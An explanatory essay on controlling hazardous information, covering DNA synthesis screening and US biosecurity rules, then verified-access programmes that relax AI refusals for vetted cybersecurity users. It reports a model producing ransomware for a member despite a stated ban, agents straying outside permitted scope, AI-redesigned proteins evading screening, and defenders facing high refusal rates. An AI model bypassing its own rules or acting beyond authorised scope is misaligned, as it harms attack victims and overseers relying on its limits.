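People who favour openness argue that defenders are numerous and hard to identify in advance. A committee might approve the famous flu centres but overlook the veterinary laboratory that will be the first to encounter a dangerous strain. One reply, drawn from the minority's doubts about surveillance, is that if few laboratories can use the details yet, publication can wait until more of them can.

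Openness also allows other scientists to repeat experiments and find mistakes. The H5N1 case partly supports this, because the board became less worried once more experts had questioned the authors. But that questioning took place in closed meetings before publication, so a supporter of restriction could say that a few dozen specialists provided enough scrutiny. Outsiders, unable to see the evidence, would then have to trust the specialists' judgement, and the specialists split two to one on Fouchier's paper.

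Advocates of restriction argue that an editor who is unsure has a reason to wait, because a journal can publish withheld details later but can't take them back once they are published. Opponents reply that an outbreak during the wait can't be undone either, and that the details might have helped to stop it.

Restriction also seems prudent because a published paper has many possible readers. If 10,000 people read it and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one does so is about 1%. With ten million readers, misuse is almost certain. Most people, however, have no laboratory, materials or relevant skills. An expert who lacks only what the paper contains could still misuse it, but a defence that works against any attacker might stop her, and so might controls on what she needs to buy.

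### Withholding a sequence until there is a defence

In 2013 Stephen Arnon and Jason Barash of the California Department of Public Health reported finding what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, in a sample from a sick infant. Existing antitoxins did not seem to work against it, so after consulting government agencies they published the discovery without the genetic sequence. Tests by other scientists later showed that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin, and the sequence is now public.

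Delaying publication until a countermeasure exists can protect people without anyone having to identify the dangerous readers. Suppose a missing detail would raise an expert's probability of doing serious harm from 0.10 to 0.60, but only from 0.02 to 0.04 once hospitals have a working antitoxin. The marginal bound then falls from 0.50 to 0.02, whoever reads the paper. Software companies rely on the same effect when they keep a flaw secret until they have a fix. Selective disclosure leaves the information just as dangerous to the public, so it fails whenever the wrong person gets a copy.

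Delaying publication helps only if someone can develop or confirm a defence and the information does not come out another way in the meantime. The people working on the defence may also need what is being withheld. For the toxin, that meant sharing material with a few specialist laboratories, which is much easier than finding every legitimate reader in the world. The H5N1 papers were delayed by about half a year, but that time was spent mainly on clarifying the results, and no new defence made the details safer to publish.

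### Checking DNA orders and the people who place them

Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. A customer sends a sequence, which is only text, and receives the corresponding molecule. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness agency, notes that genetic sequence data are openly available and that people with ill intent could exploit them. Synthesis companies therefore have a second chance to stop an attacker who already has the sequence.

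A company that screens its orders checks the customer and compares each sequence with known sequences of concern, those linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If an order raises an alarm, staff can ask for more evidence before they make or ship anything. Edward You, a former FBI agent who helped develop the first federal guidance in 2010, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the drafters had to ask what people were ordering and with what intent. He writes that they had more expertise on the sequences and did much less about intent.

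Checking identity works better for a material than for a text. A DNA company already needs a payment and a delivery address, and it keeps the product until the check is complete. Few customers order sequences of concern, so the company can examine those customers closely, and an honest one usually still gets the product after a delay. Copying DNA in a laboratory takes equipment and skill, and US guidance asks for records when customers transfer risky sequences to somebody else. A text can reach a thousand people in a minute without leaving such a record. These measures don't reveal what a customer will do with a legitimate order, and an insider like the suspect in the anthrax case would probably pass the identity check.

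Screening can lower the harm bound for a text even if the screeners never know who read it. Suppose the expert missing one piece needs a DNA order for any attack, and the supplier stops nine malicious orders in ten. If she can try only once, her probability of doing serious harm falls from 0.10 to 0.01 without the text and from 0.60 to 0.06 with it, so the marginal bound is 0.05 instead of 0.50. If she can try ten suppliers whose errors are independent, she has a 65% chance of getting an order through, and the bound rises to about 0.33. If she knows of a supplier that doesn't screen at all, the bound returns to 0.50.

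This is why the proportion of companies that screen matters. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal for 2030 of having more than 80% of DNA suppliers and synthesizer makers screen both orders and customers. They also want 90% of providers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests, and enough uncertainty about the rest that an attacker can't tell which company might let an order through. Without that uncertainty, a determined attacker would go to a company that doesn't screen.

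Dangerous sequences are also getting harder to recognise. NTI describes research that used AI to redesign harmful proteins into variants that screening tools missed. After several organisations jointly fixed the tools, they detected 72% of the variants on average, and 97% of those most likely to still function.

Benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, weaken the distinction between text and material. Once a laboratory has one, a file is again most of what an attacker needs. DNA companies no longer have a shipment to stop, so the machine itself has to do the screening.

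### US rules in late 2026

Screening in the United States began as voluntary good practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from the 2010 guidance to a condition of federal funding, which a 2025 executive order put in doubt. The White House issued a replacement, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal funding for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers.

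Those suppliers must verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. They must also screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA sequence, with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. A benchtop machine must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

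The new US rules on synthetic DNA don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting in *Science*, describes other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that an attacker might split an order among several suppliers to avoid the length threshold. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules leave out benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work.

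Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole US market. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, security experts and former White House officials called in June for mandatory screening. Foreign suppliers might follow US rules to keep their American customers, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that this could spread screening worldwide without a treaty.

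A separate policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), covers the research itself and replaced the 2024 rules on dual-use research. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, broadly meaning work that could make a biological agent more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment, and could have serious consequences for society. Proposals that might fall into this category need a risk assessment and review by a single government-wide body. According to CITI Program, a research-training organisation, the earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens and types of experiment, whereas the new ones depend on the possible consequences. Purely computational work remains eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign entity the government considers a concern.

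This flexibility makes the policy harder to predict. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who supports stricter controls, says agencies could implement it anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively. Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. Federal agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance, and the University of Nebraska–Lincoln must comply fully by 17 January 2027, according to UNL's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers*.

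The July policy's definition of serious consequences also includes information hazards as a possible contributor. A project's safeguards may include managing how scientists share results and telling a journal about the risks before they submit a paper. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, an official summary, adds that the government does not intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research. The safeguards give funders and institutions some influence over a paper before it appears, but they don't provide the controlled-access system the NSABB requested in 2012, through which a flu laboratory abroad could apply for details a journal had left out.

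## Verified access to AI models

AI companies built their own controlled-access system for computer security in 2026. OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the announcement, gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could be the first step toward a repair or an attack. OpenAI later compared how GPT-5.5 responds when an ordinary user and a verified user ask, in the same words, for a demonstration exploit for a flaw that is already public. The ordinary user gets a warning or an offer of defensive tools, and the verified user gets a different response.

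### OpenAI's Daybreak

Trusted Access for Cyber is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and research into new vulnerabilities. The table shows what each tier added at the end of November, according to OpenAI.

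| Models | Not approved | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | standard safeguards | fewer refusals | fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | standard safeguards | standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red | fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | standard safeguards | standard safeguards | fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | no access | no access | fewer refusals |
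| GPT-6 Cyber | no access | no access | fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue. An independent researcher can therefore get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but not from the newer GPT-6.2 models.

To join, an individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes the identity check as combining government ID verification through the company Persona with other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. Individuals also need a hardware security key, a small device that stores a login credential and prevents it from being copied. Existing members had until 1 October to register one. According to OpenAI, a member who switches off the required account protection can lose access and must then repeat the identity check. Organisations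 go through a separate review, and their administrators decide which employees or projects can use Daybreak.

Approval leaves many safeguards in place. On current models, members get fewer refusals only if they switch Daybreak on for the request. OpenAI's systems may still block a request or send it to another model, and the model itself may refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with all its safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, which removed the filters around the model but did not change its training to refuse. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

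OpenAI has also had to correct a technical fault in its identity check, and it withdrew access from the affected Blue accounts, which all belonged to individuals. It apologised, called the fault its own error and invited the users to reapply, but didn't promise to readmit them. Its notice doesn't include the number of accounts or the nature of the fault. The fault may have let people through without a full check, in which case passing was weaker evidence about a user than OpenAI had assumed; otherwise, honest researchers lost access because of OpenAI's error.

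### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic started its programme in April with one level of access and divided it into three levels in October. The current rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Most users allowed | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | organisations and individuals | no default limit for organisations; one for individuals | two days |
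| Red Team Access | authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | organisations | 75 | two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | organisations | 25 | none |

All three tiers include Anthropic's newest Mythos model. For individuals, Anthropic limits the kinds of work its newest models will do, while OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on the newest models.

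An individual applicant needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For a company to get Red Team Access, its in-house testers must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and must show professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. A small testing firm can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work for a client. The evidence of authorisation is important because certificates show skill, and relying on them alone could favour dangerous applicants.

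In October Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page also listed five factors that affect eligibility:

- The nature of the work, since the programme is meant for defence.
- Whether Anthropic can confirm who the organisation is and what it does.
- The environment in which the organisation operates, including the risk that somebody diverts the capabilities or that a government compels the organisation to hand over access.
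- Whom the work is for. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.
- The tier, with stricter requirements for higher tiers.

The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave early Mythos models to organisations that protect critical software. These organisations move into the Specialized Access tier without a new review for current models.

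Approval covers work on the member's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to serve customers, and its customers may not prompt the model or see its raw output. In a managed service, for example, the firm's staff operate Claude and hand over a finished report. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious user with direct access can try to steer the model toward an attack, but a customer who receives only a repair cannot ask it for an exploit. A skilled customer might still infer the flaw from the repair, so this restriction works best when the customer owns the code.

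The programme changes only the safeguards on cybersecurity. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it announced a Life Sciences Verification Program for the virologists and toxicologists whose work Claude Fable 5 still blocked in August. Liu describes Mythos 5.1 in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* as the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards for vetted people. An ordinary user and a vetted biologist therefore get different safeguards only because of what Anthropic knows about them.

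### The problem each requirement addresses

The requirements address different ways that an answer can reach someone who shouldn't have it, or that a member can turn out to be someone who shouldn't have access.

| Requirement | Main problem it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID, selfie, business registration | false identity | a real person with harmful plans |
| Hardware key or other login that resists phishing | stolen accounts | a member who lends out the key |
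| Short-lived API keys (passwords for software) | stolen accounts | a thief who acts before the key expires |
| Company devices and network controls | stolen accounts and sharing | an insider at the company |
| User limits, bans on resale, separate approval for customer work | sharing | a member who copies out an answer |
| Background checks | a harmful past that an applicant conceals | somebody with a clean record |
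| Advance approval for each test, signed legal statements | lack of accountability | a member who lies and doesn't fear the penalty |
| Data retention and monitoring | changed intent and lack of accountability | harm that follows from one ordinary-looking question |

Both companies have tightened account security. At Anthropic, members with Defense Access must already use multi-factor authentication and replace API keys every seven days. From 15 December, their login method must also resist phishing, and they may no longer use static or long-lived API keys. These measures reduce the chance that a malicious expert gets in with a stolen login, but not the chance that she passes the identity check under her own name.

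### Monitoring after admission

A credential is evidence about a person's past. If a network administrator who has lost her job decides to attack her former employer, her passport and certificates stay the same, but her requests may change. She might ask the model to examine a server she no longer has permission to test. Nobody could have learned this when she applied for access, because she hadn't done it yet and perhaps hadn't thought of it.

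The hypothetical credential check described earlier admitted 30 malicious members and 599,400 benign ones, so about one member in 20,000 was malicious. If monitoring flags half of the malicious members and one in 1,000 of the benign ones, it flags 15 malicious members and about 600 benign ones, or one malicious member in every 41 people flagged. Staff could then ask only those 615 people to prove that they have permission for their work, whereas a second credential check would have to include all the members.

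*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) compares Anthropic's programme with the know-your-customer rules for banks. These rules require banks to confirm a customer's identity, learn what the customer's normal activity looks like and examine risky customers more closely.

Monitoring requires records, and Anthropic makes data retention a condition of membership. By default, its staff can review what its automated systems flag. However, organisations that already have an exemption for certain models can use the programme internally without Anthropic storing their data. In April, OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it might limit uses it can't see, particularly where customers reach its models through another company's platform. Customers who use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention must set up what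 OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

Monitoring reveals more about a long task than about a short explanation. When a model spends hours testing a server, its commands show which server it is testing and what it is doing there. An expert who is missing one fact can ask a single question about buffer overflows and do everything else on her own computer. Even if her next question reveals her intent, she already has the fact. The record of her questions might still help the police find her afterwards, and that prospect might deter her.

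Records of a model's actions can also reveal accidents. OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry risks from misuse and from misalignment, in which a model pursues something its user didn't intend. An honest tester's agent could stray onto a system she has no permission to touch, and no check on her would prevent that. OpenAI encourages members to use a mode that reviews riskier actions before an agent carries them out. OpenAI's November announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

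### Results so far

There is little public evidence about how well these programmes work. OpenAI announced in April that it planned to expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but this does not show how many have joined. Anthropic mentions high demand for Red Team Access but appears to have published no membership figures. Neither company appears to have published how many honest applicants it turns away, how often its safeguards wrongly block approved members, or how many members have misused their access.

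OpenAI's completion rates show that GPT-5.6 Cyber answers far more of the risky requests than GPT-5.6 Sol does, as OpenAI trained it to do. They don't measure how often the people sending such requests are honest. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, but gives no figure for members of the programmes.

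Individual accounts suggest that early checks were quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. Helton got approval within a few days and judged the check not very robust. Anthropic had told him that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, was still forbidden, but Claude produced some when he asked. One researcher ran this test in April, before the three tiers existed, so it is weak evidence of the present failure rate. It still shows that a model may not enforce a rule for members.

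Some evidence from biology suggests that professional standing doesn't show a person's intent. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic described five cases in September in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder doesn't indicate that the scientists belonged to a verified-access programme, so the cases don't count as failures of one. But the qualifications of scientists like these would probably help them get into such a programme.

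OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for organisations, that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but meaningfully reduce the risk alongside its other safeguards. This is a claim about average harm, and a programme could satisfy it while still admitting the worst-case reader.

### Privacy and exclusion

Members give up a good deal of privacy. The companies or their contractors handle passports and perhaps selfies, and may keep a record of everything a member asks. For a security tester, this record could include unfixed flaws in a client's systems, which would be valuable to a thief. To address this, Anthropic plans a service called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. It won't help individuals on personal plans. Anthropic also points out that nobody needs the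 programme for everyday secure programming, such as checking the length of an input, so people who dislike the terms can stay out. That is a reasonable reply to programmers who only do such work, but not to professionals who need to write exploits.

Independent researchers may be just as honest and skilled as the staff of a large company, but they can't apply for the higher tiers at OpenAI or Anthropic. The practical reason is that an organisation can supervise its testers and has more to lose if one of them commits a crime. Both companies admit individuals to their lower tiers. They also fund security work, with OpenAI committing $10 million in credits and Anthropic $35 million for open-source software, but credits don't allow an independent researcher to do the work that the safeguards block.

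Foreign researchers face further limits. Daybreak isn't available in every region, which OpenAI attributes to its identity and eligibility requirements. A power company outside the US that wants Specialized Access depends on a review involving the US government, even if its own government has authorised the tests. Anthropic says it is working with US officials to make more organisations eligible, both in the US and abroad. But a US order can also end foreign access overnight, as the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. Attackers don't avoid countries where defenders lack access, so excluding those defenders weakens security as well as being unfair.

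### Who decides

The programmes also give two companies considerable power over the cybersecurity profession. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage, and that AI companies now help decide which defenders have it. A testing firm that waits months for approval could lose clients to a rival that was approved sooner.

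OpenAI replied in April that it would be neither practical nor appropriate for it to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It wanted to rely on objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate decisions over time. Its current criteria leave more room for judgement, because they include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. Support staff can't overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

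Some secrecy is justified, because fully explaining each rejection would help attackers write better applications. But an outside reviewer could examine the reasons in confidence and correct mistakes like OpenAI's verification error. Banks can also refuse customers, but unlike AI companies, they check customers under rules that governments wrote.

### Open-weight models

A person who downloads an open-weight model can run it without proving their identity, and no company sees the requests. OpenAI expected this problem when it began its programme, predicting in February that many models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

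Open models reduce the value of verification. In the earlier example, a weaker open model helped the expert missing one piece almost as much as the explanation did, so a check that sends her to that model lowers her chance of doing serious harm by only 0.05. Once an open model explains the subject equally well, the check no longer lowers that chance at all, but honest members still have to submit their passports.

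The companies' best reply is that a delay is useful. Anthropic describes Project Glasswing as a window in which defenders could find and repair flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. If administrators repair a flaw during that time, an open model released a year later can't use that flaw against their systems. The delay helps a hospital much less if it can't get access to the restricted model or takes two years to install the repair.
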